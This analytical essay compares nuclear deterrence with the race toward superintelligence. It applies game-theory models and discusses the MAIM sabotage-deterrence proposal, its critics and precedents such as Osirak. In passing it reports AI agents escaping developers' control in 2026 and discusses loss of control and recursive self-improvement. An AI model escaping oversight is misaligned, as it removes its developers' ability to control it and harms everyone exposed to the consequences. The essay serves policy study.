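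But the United States in Vietnam and the Soviet Union in Afghanistan also accepted defeat by enemies that had no nuclear weapons, without using their own. Fear of nuclear retaliation explains little of that restraint, which many scholars attribute to a moral taboo. The political scientist John Mueller has argued that after 1945 the great powers did not want another world war anyway. If so, $G$ was already so low that even a small $r$ would have been enough.

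Those who stress the role of luck point to the false alarms, and to the Soviet submarine that nearly used a nuclear torpedo during the Cuban crisis. Sceptics answer that in most of these incidents, several more people and procedures stood in the way of war. That is true of 1979, when the alarm never reached the president, and probably of 1983. But counting the remaining barriers repeats the mistake the Joint Chiefs made with the arming mechanisms on their bombs, because a crisis can weaken several barriers at once. It makes officers more ready to believe an alarm, puts forces on higher alert and leaves less time to check.

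The length of the peace cannot show whether deterrence or luck has prevented nuclear war, because both are consistent with the record so far. It does roughly limit how high the average risk could plausibly have been. If the chance of nuclear war were above about 3.6 percent in every year, the chance of 81 years without one would be below 5 percent. A constant risk much higher than that is therefore hard to believe, although the risk in a single year such as 1962 could have been far higher. The chance of 81 years without nuclear war would be 44 percent at a risk of 1 percent a year and 92 percent at 0.1 percent, so the record fits either figure fairly well. Over the next hundred years, a risk of 1 percent a year would mean a 63 percent chance of nuclear war, and 0.1 percent a year would mean about a 10 percent chance.

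## Why competition to build AI follows a different logic

Those percentages describe the chance that somebody uses a nuclear weapon. A government can own thousands of bombs and fire none of them, and retaliation threatens only a government that fires. With advanced AI, the dangerous act may be building it. Developers could lose control of a system while they are still training or testing it, when most of the escapes of 2026 happened. The damage would not depend on an enemy's response, and at worst it would hit the builder, its rivals and everyone else.

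Hunter Ash wrote on social media that a country can build nuclear weapons without using them, but that if the people who worry about AI safety are right, making a superintelligence and "firing" it are the same action. In his view, nobody can hold a superintelligence in reserve as a deterrent, so nobody can safely stop racing. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a LessWrong post by a philosophy teacher, quotes and disputes this argument.

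A builder may also expect AI to remove its rival's power to retaliate. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, point out that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage only if it could undermine the other side's nuclear deterrent. Undermining that deterrent would make the gain $G$ in the deterrence condition $rL > G$ enormous and push the chance of retaliation $r$ towards zero. Nobody knows whether an AI could find missile submarines at sea, but a government that thinks it could has reason to race and to fear losing.

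The closest nuclear parallel is therefore the race to build the bomb, before there was any stand-off. The LessWrong post models this race with simple payoffs. Building costs 1, and a country that alone has the bomb can take 2 from its rival. A lone builder ends up with 1 and its rival with −2. If both build, neither can take anything and each ends up with −1. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each country does better by building whatever its rival does, yet both would prefer that neither had built. With AI, building could also destroy both players.

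### A game of racing and holding

Suppose two rivals each choose whether to race for superintelligence or hold back. If both hold, each gets 0. If at least one races and no disaster follows, the winner gains 10 and the loser loses 10. A disaster costs each of them 90. If both race, each wins half the time. Let $e$ be the risk of disaster with one racer and $d$ the risk with two. The average payoffs are:

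- racing alone: $10(1-e) - 90e = 10 - 100e$
- holding while the rival races: $-10(1-e) - 90e = -10 - 80e$
- both racing: $0 \times (1-d) - 90d = -90d$

The numbers are invented, but three pairs of risks are enough to produce three different games.

| Risk of disaster | Both hold | Race alone | Hold while the rival races | Both race | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $e = d = 5\%$ | 0 | 5 | −14 | −4.5 | Prisoner's dilemma |
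| $e = d = 20\%$ | 0 | −10 | −26 | −18 | Stag hunt |
| $e = 5\%$, $d = 20\%$ | 0 | 5 | −14 | −18 | Chicken |

With both risks at 5 percent, racing is always the better choice. It yields 5 instead of 0 if the rival holds, and −4.5 instead of −14 if the rival races. So both race and get −4.5, though both would get 0 if both held.

At 20 percent, racing alone yields −10, so a player who expects the rival to hold should hold too. A player who expects the rival to race should race, because racing then yields −18 and holding yields −26. Mutual holding and mutual racing are therefore both equilibria. The name "stag hunt" comes from a story about two hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone. Each will wait for the stag only if he trusts the other not to run off after a hare.

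In the last row, competitive pressure makes disaster much more likely. Each player then wants to race if the other holds, and to hold if the other races. As in other games of chicken, the player who first convinces the other that it will never stop gets the better result. The race becomes a game of chicken only if the second racer adds a lot of danger. With $e$ at 5 percent, $d$ must be above about 15.6 percent.

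Racing against a rival who holds back is worthwhile only if $10 - 100e$ is positive, so the game stops being a prisoner's dilemma once the risk passes 10 percent. In general, with a prize of $W$ and a disaster that brings a loss of $L$, the crossover is at $W/(W+L)$. A nearly identical model in the LessWrong post gives the same figure. Ash had claimed that an agreement to stop would need a risk "well north of 50%". That is true only if $L$ is no larger than $W$, which is hard to believe when the disaster kills the winner.

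But a stag hunt can still end in a race. If both risks equal $r$, a player should hold only if it thinks the chance that its rival will hold is above

$$\frac{1-r}{9r}$$

The two sides need less trust in each other when both believe the technology is more dangerous. At a risk of 12 percent, the rival has to be 81 percent likely to hold, compared with 44 percent at a risk of 20 percent and 11 percent at a risk of 50 percent.

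The post also notes, correctly, that the crossover does not depend on how bad it is to lose. But the worse losing is, the more trust the players need. If the penalty for losing were 40 instead of 10, a player facing a 20 percent risk would need to be 67 percent sure of its rival, up from 44 percent. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whom the post also quotes, bases his case on the fear of losing. He calls an international safety treaty "fanciful" because a country a few months behind might never catch up and breaking the agreement would be too easy.

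### When the disaster cancels out

A player whose rival is already racing chooses between two bad results. If a second racer adds no risk, so that both risks equal $r$, the advantage of racing over holding is

$$-90r - \left[-10(1-r) - 90r\right] = 10(1-r)$$

The disaster term, $-90r$, appears in both payoffs and cancels, because holding back would not protect a player from a disaster that its rival causes. The remaining difference favors racing at any risk short of certainty. Even with a 99 percent chance of disaster, racing would be better by 0.1.

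Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, builds a model of the race for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most human cognitive work, around this cancellation. Let $V$ be the value of the prize, $I$ the cost of deploying first, $D$ the cost of a disaster to each side and $\pi$ the chance that the system is safe. In the strictest version the winner takes everything. The leader then expects $\pi V - (1-\pi)D - I$ and the follower expects $-(1-\pi)D$. Leading is better than following whenever

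$$V > \frac{I}{\pi}$$

and $D$ has dropped out. Deploying is worth doing for its own sake only if the leader's payoff is above zero, which requires

$$V > \frac{I + (1-\pi)D}{\pi}$$

With $I = 1$, $D = 90$ and an 80 percent chance of safety, the thresholds are 1.25 and 23.75. If the prize is worth an amount between them, each side deploys even though it expects to lose from it. Tan calls this range the "suicide region". Doubling $D$, the damage from a disaster, raises the upper threshold to 46.25 but leaves the lower one unchanged, so a worse disaster enlarges the region without deterring either side.

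In Tan's model of a nuclear stand-off, a country that waits survives and gets a payoff of 0. A first strike then has to meet the higher threshold, which rises with $D$, so a more destructive war is a stronger deterrent. A short policy version of the argument, published by the Lowy Institute, concludes that mutual destruction has become "merely a baseline condition" of the AI race.

Fear of disaster can even speed up a race. Suppose a developer believes its own system has an 85 percent chance of being safe and its rival's has an 80 percent chance. Going first then seems to lower everyone's risk by five percentage points, which is worth $0.05 \times 90 = 4.5$ in the example. Tan calls this the "saviour premium" and finds the reasoning in public statements by Amodei, Musk and Altman. At most one of the three can be right about being the safest, and the premium is largest for whoever worries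 most about disaster.

The argument's weak point is its assumption that the rival will deploy. A follower suffers the disaster only because somebody else has deployed. If the rival would also wait, the payoff from racing should be compared with 0, and the size of the disaster matters again. In the 20 percent game above, the cancellation explains why it is an equilibrium for both to race, but it doesn't remove the equilibrium in which both hold. Tan partly accepts this when comparing the paper with the RAND model in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025). In that model, cooperation becomes more stable once the perceived downsides of AGI exceed the first-mover advantage. Tan replies that the model describes the choice before a race begins, whereas the suicide region applies to a race already under way.

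That reply is reasonable, but "under way" is a matter of degree. Neither the United States nor China has deployed a superintelligence, and either can still slow down. The cancellation also fails if a second racer adds risk, as in the chicken game.

Tan proposes changing the payoffs, either by making the leader post a large deposit that it forfeits if it deploys without a safety certificate, or by guaranteeing the loser part of the prize. With the numbers above, the deposit would have to be 180, twice one side's loss from the disaster, and the loser's share about 49 percent. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) objects that such remedies need an enforcer with power over both rivals, and none exists. It suggests a voluntary scheme that would fund safety research with part of the gains from the race.

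### How racing erodes safety

So far the risks have been fixed numbers. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), which later models build on, they depend on the race. Each team chooses a level of safety $s$ between 0 and 1, which is also the chance that its AI is safe if it wins. Safety slows a team down, and the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Each team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at $1-m$, where $m$ measures the enmity between the teams.

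Suppose two teams both know that one of them leads by $\Delta$. If the leader chooses safety $s$, the other team can accept defeat, which is worth $s(1-m)$. Or it can cut its own safety to just under $s - \Delta$ and overtake, which is worth almost $s - \Delta$. To stay ahead, the leader has to make defeat at least as attractive to the other team as overtaking, so

$$s(1-m) \geq s - \Delta \quad\Rightarrow\quad s \leq \frac{\Delta}{m}$$

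With total enmity ($m = 1$) and a lead of 0.3, the leader can maintain a safety level of only 0.3, and the race ends in disaster 70 percent of the time. With half the enmity, safety rises to 0.6 and the risk falls to 40 percent. If the teams are evenly matched, both abandon safety altogether. The paper also finds that adding teams or giving them better information about each other's progress can increase the danger.

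The model leaves out the option of not building AI and the possibility that a disaster would be worse than losing to a bitter enemy. Abraham and colleagues add that it does not account for the incentives behind the players' investment decisions.

The result about information also does not always hold. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024) find that the effect of information depends on what the rivals learn. Rivals compete less if they discover that they are far apart, but cut safety drastically if they discover that they are close. On balance, races are safer when rivals know each other's capabilities than when each knows only its own, except where a small lead almost decides the outcome.

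Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022) models a race in which rivals can wait until they understand a technology better. A laggard that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, does not use the risky technology unless it catches up. A hostile laggard close behind the leader cuts corners, because taking that risk is its only chance of winning. In that case the shared risk falls if the laggard catches up, whereas in the older model an even race is the most dangerous. So a bigger American lead over China would not necessarily make the race safer.

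The finding that spending on safety can increase total risk comes from the same paper. The race-or-hold game gives an extreme example. Suppose both sides put the risk of racing at 20 percent and trust each other enough to hold, so the actual risk is zero. Researchers then find a way to cut the risk of racing to 5 percent. Racing becomes the better choice for each side, so both race and the actual risk rises to 5 percent. If both sides had already been racing at 20 percent, the same discovery would have cut the actual risk by three-quarters. Safety research is therefore much more likely to reduce total risk when a race is already happening than when fear is preventing one.

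### Is the race self-defeating?

Katzke and Futerman grant the two main assumptions made by advocates of racing, which are that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage and that states are rational, well informed and concerned above all with survival. They argue that if these assumptions are true, a race would be extremely dangerous in three ways.

A rival that expects to lose its nuclear deterrent might attack the AI project before it is finished. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) likewise argues that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war. The state building the AI might also lose control of it. Other states could keep pace with gradual progress, so only a very fast jump in capability is likely to give one state a decisive advantage. Such a jump would leave little time to work out how to control the AI. If the state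 does keep control, the few people in charge would have the same advantage over their own country's courts, legislature and army as over foreign enemies.

The paper gives an example of how a government might reason. Suppose the United States thinks that building superintelligence carries a 10 percent risk of losing control. It also thinks that if it holds back, there is a 20 percent chance that China will build one, which it considers equally bad whether or not China keeps control. So it builds. But if it could be sure that China would also hold back, it would not build, because building would carry a 10 percent risk and holding back would carry none. Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma, another name for a stag hunt.

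Their argument works best against people who want a race because they expect a sudden and total victory. It doesn't show that the real situation is a stag hunt. They take no position on how likely loss of control is, and say that a "non-negligible" chance of the three dangers is enough for states to prefer mutual restraint. But that preference isn't enough to make the situation a stag hunt, since players in a prisoner's dilemma share it. In the game above, the risk also has to exceed 10 percent. The risks of war and the end of democracy would count towards that total, which makes the threshold easier to reach.

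Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, calculate how bad a disaster would have to be before a pause served a state's own interest. They assume that racing carries a 15 percent risk and slows down any rival who pauses relative to the racer. The result depends on the cost of disaster $C$, measured against a safe victory worth 1. If two states are level, the winner takes everything and skill largely decides who wins, their formulas give these ranges:

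| Cost of disaster | What each state should do |
|---|---|
| Below about 1.6 | Race, whatever the rival does |
| About 1.6 to 8.9 | Pause if the rival pauses, race if it races |
| Above about 8.9 | Pause, whatever the rival does |

When one state is ahead, there can also be a range in which the leader pauses and the other state races to overtake it. If the winner's advantage is 30 percent smaller, the first threshold for evenly matched states falls from 1.6 to 0.8.

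The bottom row seems to contradict the cancellation result, under which holding back alone never benefits a state, because a state that "pauses" in this model is really a very careful competitor. It can still win, about 18 percent of the time against an equally capable racer, and its AI is then perfectly safe. A country that actually stopped work would have no chance of winning, so the case for pausing alone is much weaker than the table suggests. The preprint has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

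### Disputed risks, gradual gains and many builders

All these results depend on disputed numbers. Roussel and colleagues base their 15 percent partly on surveys of more than 2,700 AI researchers, in which 38 to 51 percent of respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. Many others gave less. The LessWrong post reports that, among company heads, Amodei and Musk have put the risk at 10 percent or more, while Demis Hassabis will say only that it is "definitely non-zero". If a disaster is nine times as bad as victory is good, some experts' estimates imply a prisoner's dilemma and others imply a stag hunt.

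Disagreement between the rivals is worse than shared uncertainty. Suppose one country puts both risks at 5 percent and the other puts them at 20 percent. The first will race whatever the second does. The second would prefer to hold back if the first did, but it knows the first won't, so it races too. The less worried country therefore decides the outcome for both. After Hiroshima, nuclear powers had less room for this kind of disagreement.

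The assumption of a single winner may also be wrong. According to Hatz, scholars tend to avoid calling AI competition as a whole an arms race, because AI has so many uses besides weapons. If countries develop it gradually and copy each other, the one that comes second may lose little. Suppose the loser gives up 2 instead of 10. Then if the risk is below about 4 percent, both sides prefer racing to holding, and their competition is no longer a trap. A smaller prize for the winner makes restraint easier. If victory were worth only 2, mutual restraint would hold at a risk above about 2 percent. Gradual progress could therefore make a pause either unnecessary or easier, depending on how dangerous the technology is.

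It also oversimplifies the choice between racing and holding. In the RAND model, countries choose whether to develop AGI at normal speed or faster, and exactly one is assumed to succeed. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States neither race nor try to restrict progress, but prepare to withstand hostile uses of AI whatever the pace. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) adds accumulating risks to a race model and finds that they could create conditions for cooperation.

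Most models have two players, usually the United States and China. Abraham and colleagues assume that governments steer their companies, but in America the companies mostly decide for themselves. A firm that loses to another firm loses customers and investors, not its country's independence, so stopping should be easier for it than for a state. But there are more firms than superpowers. If a company has eight rivals and each is 90 percent likely to hold back, the chance that all eight do is $0.9^8$, or 43 percent. That is just below the 44 percent that the two-player game required at a 20 percent risk. Tan thinks the cancellation result still applies with more players, and Roussel and colleagues expect extra players to make a pause harder to sustain.

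### Pledges and replies in 2026

Anthropic had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it dropped that promise from its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety commitments. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

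The models roughly predict Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to pause. A developer that promises to stop regardless of what others do falls behind if they carry on, and in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's race model, the leader can only be as safe as the size of its lead allows. Commercial pressure would explain the change just as well. How much safety was lost depends on what Anthropic's rivals believe. If they put the risk at 5 percent, a pause by Anthropic would only have improved their chance of winning. If they put it at 20 percent, a firm promise by Anthropic to pause would have made pausing their best response, and dropping that promise removed one of the few things that could have reassured them.

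Amodei proposed outside evaluators in his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wrote that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, "is starting to happen across the industry". He also called for AI companies to coordinate the pace of progress and for governments to cooperate globally. Anthropic acted alone only on the evaluators, a step that would set it back little if nobody followed. It made slowing down, which would set it back more, depend on others, which is sensible in a stag hunt.

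Sam Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier", and Elon Musk posted "Dario is right", according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development*. Their words are weak evidence of what they will do. In the 20 percent game, a player who intends to race gets −10 if its rival holds and −18 if it doesn't, so it would like its rival to believe in a pause. Stopping work is better evidence, because a company gives something up to do it. OpenAI's pauses after its agents escaped also count somewhat against Tan's prediction that smaller disasters will not slow the race, although the August pause lasted only two weeks. Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry did not need to slow down, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*.

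The American government was less receptive than most of the companies. In late September President Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel as military and trade talks continue*. He had just agreed with China to set up a channel for AI incidents, which does not commit either country to slowing down.

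China's position is harder to judge. The LessWrong post notes that Xi Jinping mentioned "loss of control" in a recent speech, but its author does not claim to know how much weight to give that. Chinese companies are also investing heavily. According to Roussel and colleagues, the head of Alibaba has announced a plan for superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment. Charles Ferguson (2026) thinks in *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race* that the major powers could not trust any pact, because developers can hide or falsify software and training data.

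American officials who hear Xi's warning have to guess whether he believes it. Chinese officials have to make the same guess about Amodei's essay, whose advice the US president rejects. In the 20 percent game, a government should race if it thinks the other side is less than 44 percent likely to hold back, even if it would much prefer that both stop.

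## Deterring AI projects by threat of sabotage

A government that doubts its rival's restraint can threaten to stop the rival's AI project rather than race against it. In March 2025, Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (a former head of Google) and Alexandr Wang (then head of the data company Scale AI) proposed a system of deterrence built on such threats. They called it mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction (MAD).

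### The proposal

If only one state had AI scientists and engineers better than any human, it might develop new weapons faster than anyone could respond, and might even disable its rivals' nuclear forces. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) restate this case and answer its critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. They write that an American promise to use superintelligence peacefully would not reassure Russia, and that Russia would be no safer if the Americans lost control of the system, so it has a reason to intervene either way.

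The route that worries them most is an "intelligence recursion," in which AI systems do AI research by themselves and design their own successors. The United States and China may be only months apart in AI. A recursion could turn such a lead into an overwhelming one, while people supervised the work less than ever.

A worried state would escalate in steps, from spying and covert interference to open cyberattacks, then physical attacks on data centres, and finally hostilities that go beyond AI. Starting with the mildest responses gives the other side a chance to back down. Under the proposal, governments would keep the arrangement stable by explaining these steps to each other in advance, continuing to discuss which projects they would consider intolerable, and accepting inspections. They would also avoid protecting their AI projects so heavily that a rival sees the protection as a bid for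 dominance.

The MAIM proposal combines a prediction with a recommendation. In TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, its proposers say they expect MAIM to become the default and also tell the United States what it must make clear to rivals. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, criticize the original paper for blurring the two. The distinction matters because states might sabotage each other's projects even if doing so leaves everyone worse off, and a well-designed system of threats might be desirable but never come about.

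### Denial and punishment

MAD deters by punishment, through the threat of retaliation. MAIM relies mainly on deterrence by denial, which means convincing the other side that its project will fail. In Tan's model of the AI race, retaliation is impossible once the leader has a superintelligence it controls, so any threat has to take effect before then.

Denial requires a much more reliable threat. Suppose that a successful project is worth $G$, that sabotage stops it with probability $s$, and that being stopped costs the builder $c$. Racing is worth $(1-s)G - sc$ on average, so the threat deters it when

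$$s > \frac{G}{G+c}$$

If $G = 10$ and the builder loses only the money it has spent, say $c = 1$, sabotage has to work 91 percent of the time to deter it. In the nuclear example with the same gain, an 11 percent chance of retaliation was enough because the attacker stood to lose 90. A larger gain raises the success rate that sabotage needs, to 99 percent when $G = 100$.

The RAND analysts Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr made a related objection soon after the proposal appeared. Hendrycks and Khoja quote them as saying that a state which halts its programme loses about as much as one whose programme is sabotaged. If so, it may as well carry on and hope to avoid sabotage. *Refining MAIM* (2025), a critique by David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, argues that a state that wanted to deter a project would have to threaten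 damage beyond AI as well, since sabotage would probably only delay the project. In the example, raising $c$ from 1 to 7 lowers the required success rate from 91 to 59 percent. But this would be a threat of punishment, which is more likely to escalate.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM is useful even if it doesn't stop a determined state. Such a state would have to spend heavily to protect its project, which would slow the project down, and its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions. They also doubt that any state would go ahead if it expected a robust response. The reply is reasonable, but it lowers the standard, since a state can benefit from slowing its rival and learning that the rival is hostile without having deterred it.

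Hendrycks and Khoja are more convincing when they object to critics who judge MAIM by how closely it resembles MAD. Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that made MAD work, including a clear red line, visible attacks, known attackers and retaliation that was very likely to succeed, and find most of them missing or uncertain in MAIM. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM relies neither on retaliation nor on knowing who was responsible, since sabotage that ruins a training run does so whoever carried it out. This is true of denial, but states are also supposed to use the escalation ladder to communicate. A victim that can't identify its attacker doesn't know whose red line it has crossed, and it may strike back at the wrong country.

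### Where the red line lies

A nuclear attack is easy to recognise, but the approach to superintelligence may include no event that is equally clear. Hendrycks has suggested a red line at thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research. MIRI objects that this is about the last point at which a rival could react. AIs that write ordinary software are not far from AIs that improve AI, and those might soon produce a cyberweapon able to disable a nuclear arsenal. A developer could also reach superintelligence by small steps, none big enough to justify an attack. Amodei's view that recursive self-improvement has already begun fits this gradual pattern.

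Drawing the line earlier, at dangerous capabilities, would raise other problems. Training a model to program well is likely to make it better at AI research too, even if nobody intends it. Its developers can't predict exactly how good it will be, and they can make it more capable after training by giving it better tools. MIRI would therefore draw the line much earlier still, at making advanced chips or gathering large numbers of them in one place. Outsiders can observe both, but such an early line would delay some of the benefits of advanced AI.

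Hendrycks and Khoja say that in most projections, a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave rivals time to act. If it were faster, inspections would let states agree to draw the line earlier. They concede that a threshold as vague as "AGI" would be useless, but deny that deterrence requires a precise one. American generals have said that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. Rivals seem reluctant to test that threshold, even though nobody outside knows exactly where it is.

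Wildeford and Delaney use almost the same fact to argue against MAIM. The 2018 American nuclear posture review suggested that the United States might respond to a damaging enough cyberattack with a nuclear strike, so China would risk nuclear war if it sabotaged an American AI project with such an attack. The example therefore supports the claim that vague threats can deter, but here the threat deters the country considering sabotage.

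### Detection, and whether a stable outcome exists

A red line is useful only if a rival can tell when someone has crossed it. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), a commentary by Jason Ross Arnold in AI Frontiers, argues that progress towards superintelligence is harder to observe than MAIM's proposers admit. Satellites can find a large data centre but can't show what the computers inside are doing. Even with full access to its own systems, which a foreign intelligence service would lack, OpenAI took weeks to understand what its agents were doing before the Hugging Face attack.

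The proposers expect the threat of sabotage to give states leverage to demand inspections. MIRI calls this circular, because a state can't credibly threaten to respond to something it could see only if the inspections were already in place. The state could demand inspections by threatening other targets, but the other side would have good reason to resist that kind of blackmail.

Some critics go further and claim that MAIM has no stable equilibrium. A small game shows when they are right. A builder chooses to race or hold back, and a rival chooses to attack the builder's AI projects or wait. Neither sees the other's choice in advance, and for simplicity, attacks always succeed. The builder's payoff comes first in each cell.

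| | Rival waits | Rival attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **Builder holds back** | 0, 0 | −2, −2 |
| **Builder races** | 10, −10 | −7, −2 |

The 2 subtracted from the rival's payoff for attacking is roughly its average loss from a 2 percent chance of a war in which it would lose 90. In every cell, one of the two would do better by changing its choice. If the rival waits, the builder wants to race, and if the builder races, the rival wants to attack. But if the rival attacks, the builder would rather hold back, and the rival has no reason to attack a builder that holds back.

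The only equilibrium is a mixed one, of the kind found in the game of chicken. If the builder races with probability $p$ and the rival attacks with probability $q$, each is indifferent between its two options when

$$-10p = -2 \quad\text{and}\quad 10 - 17q = -2q$$

which gives $p = 1/5$ and $q = 2/3$. The rival attacks two times out of three, and four out of five of its attacks hit a builder who was holding back. The numbers are invented, but the pattern is close to what the RAND analysts feared when they wrote of "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

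If the rival can see what the builder has chosen before acting, it will attack a builder who races, since that means losing 2 instead of 10, and leave alone one who holds back. The builder can work this out, so it holds back and nobody attacks. The claim that MAIM has no stable equilibrium is therefore right only if states can't observe each other's projects. Even when they can, deterrence works only if the risk of war is small. Once an attack has more than about an 11 percent chance of starting the war, attacking is worse for the rival than losing the race, so the threat isn't credible.

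In one version of the criticism, superintelligence has an infinite payoff, so no threat could outweigh it. But an infinite payoff would also justify any sacrifice for any project with the slightest chance of success, and no government behaves that way.

### Stopping a project without starting a war

MIRI doubts that sabotage can do more than delay an AI project. Developers watch a training run closely and can return to a saved copy if something corrupts it. Even Stuxnet, the malicious program that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, probably affected only about 11 percent of the machines it could have reached. In the war games that MIRI describes, the United States and China routinely sabotaged each other's AI projects, but both countries continued more slowly. MIRI admits the sample is small. Wildeford and Delaney add that a state could rebuild a destroyed data centre, move the work elsewhere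 or spread it over many sites.

Hendrycks and Khoja point to weaknesses in the present AI industry. Frontier AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in buildings that give off too much heat to be easily put underground. Most laboratories have lax security, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. A developer could fix these weaknesses, but only slowly, and it would lose ground in the race by doing so. This is a good argument about the near future, but it gets weaker as developers improve their security, which they also have to do to keep criminals from stealing their models.

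Mazarr explains in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also want to stop AI capabilities from spreading to terrorists. This requires strong security, but MAIM works best if foreign states can get into AI projects. Protecting projects against some methods of sabotage and not others might make matters worse. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) agrees that mutual deterrence would slow both sides, but warns of a "dangerously unstable situation" if missile strikes became the only threat that still worked, leaving states without a milder first step.

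The RAND analysts think this threat isn't credible anyway. In Mazarr's summary, neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. A state might also be able to prevent the attack if it reached superintelligence first, which gives it a reason to hurry.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor intelligence, sudden breakthroughs and early attacks are dangers of any race to superintelligence, whether or not anyone adopts MAIM. Without it, they say, states would still consider attacking, but with no agreed steps and no talks. This is a good defence of the ladder and the talks, but not of the advice to leave projects exposed, since exposure makes it easier for a government that has misread the evidence to attack.

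Cold War experience is of limited help in judging that advice. Hiding missiles in submarines made both sides safer, because a hidden missile did nothing unless somebody fired it. An AI project protected in the same way might still win the race or escape its developers' control. Protecting it is therefore stabilising only if an attack on the project would be more dangerous than the project itself.

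### Preventive attacks on nuclear programmes

The closest nuclear precedent for MAIM is preventive attack, striking a rival before it becomes too strong. Governments have usually decided against it when the rival was a great power. From 1945 to 1949 only the United States had atomic bombs, and some people wanted to use that advantage before it disappeared. The philosopher Bertrand Russell argued for threatening the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control of atomic energy. After the first Soviet test, some American officers and officials spoke openly of preventive war. In 1950 the Air Force suspended the head of its war college, General Orvil Anderson, for doing so, and President Truman publicly rejected the idea.

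Moral objections played a part, but so did practical ones. The United States had few bombs in the late 1940s, and planners did not expect them to stop the Soviet army from overrunning Western Europe. American intelligence was also poor. In July 1949 the CIA thought the Soviet Union would most probably have a bomb in mid-1953. The Soviets tested one the following month, so a government that used the estimate to time an attack would have been almost four years late.

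American officials considered attacking China's nuclear plants in 1963 and 1964 and again decided against it. These decisions are evidence against the prediction that great powers will sabotage each other's AI projects. The evidence is limited, though, because a state could still deter a rival that had the bomb, while MAIM is meant to stop a rival from becoming impossible to deter.

On 7 June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built research reactor near Baghdad that was not yet operating. Israel feared that Iraq would use the reactor to make plutonium. The United Nations Security Council unanimously condemned the attack.

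Supporters and critics of the strike still disagree about what it achieved. Supporters say that it closed the plutonium route to a bomb, and that Iraq still had no bomb when it invaded Kuwait in 1990. Critics reply that the reactor was poorly suited to making plutonium for weapons, and that French technicians and international inspectors would have been watching it. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argues that before 1981 Iraq was drifting towards the ability to build a bomb but had not firmly decided to build one. After the attack, Saddam Hussein ordered a secret uranium enrichment programme, which grew to employ several thousand people. Inspectors learned its scale only after the 1991 Gulf War.

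The strike probably delayed one route to a bomb while making Iraq more determined to find another. Nobody can be sure whether Iraq would have been closer to a weapon in 1991 without it. The *Foreign Affairs* essay that credits Israeli aircraft with destroying the Iraqi programme overstates the result, because they destroyed only a reactor. The attack denied Iraq that reactor but did not deter it from seeking a bomb.

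Part of the cause also applies to AI. Iraq's scientists kept their knowledge after the bombing, as AI researchers would, and a government that expected further attacks had good reason to hide its next attempt. Iraq could hide its work because enriching uranium did not require a large reactor. AI developers can't yet hide theirs easily, because the largest training runs need enormous data centres. If they learned to train frontier models across many small sites, they could respond to a strike by hiding their work, as Iraq did.

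Israel's 2007 strike on a reactor in Syria worked better. Israel said nothing about it in public and Syria denied having had a reactor, so neither had to escalate, which helped to avoid a war. But a MAIM escalation ladder needs attacks that send the rival a message, which is hard to do this discreetly.

Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. Both aim to stop a project rather than retaliate for an attack. But Iraq, Syria and Iran had no nuclear weapons to respond with, whereas the United States and China, which would be targets under MAIM, both do.

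### How likely is it, and would it be good?

The most careful attempt to put numbers on all this is by Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*. He breaks the prediction into three steps, taking the United States as the leader:

- China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone gets superintelligence (about 70 percent).
- Given that, China's sabotage delays American AI by at least six months (about 60 percent).
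- Given both, the United States backs down instead of risking a world war (about 60 percent).

Multiplying them gives

$$0.7 \times 0.6 \times 0.6 \approx 0.25$$

These estimates are one analyst's judgements, and the result is sensitive to them. It would be 15 percent if each estimate were ten percentage points lower and 39 percent if each were ten points higher. Delaney notes that the steps also affect each other, since China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to hit back hard.

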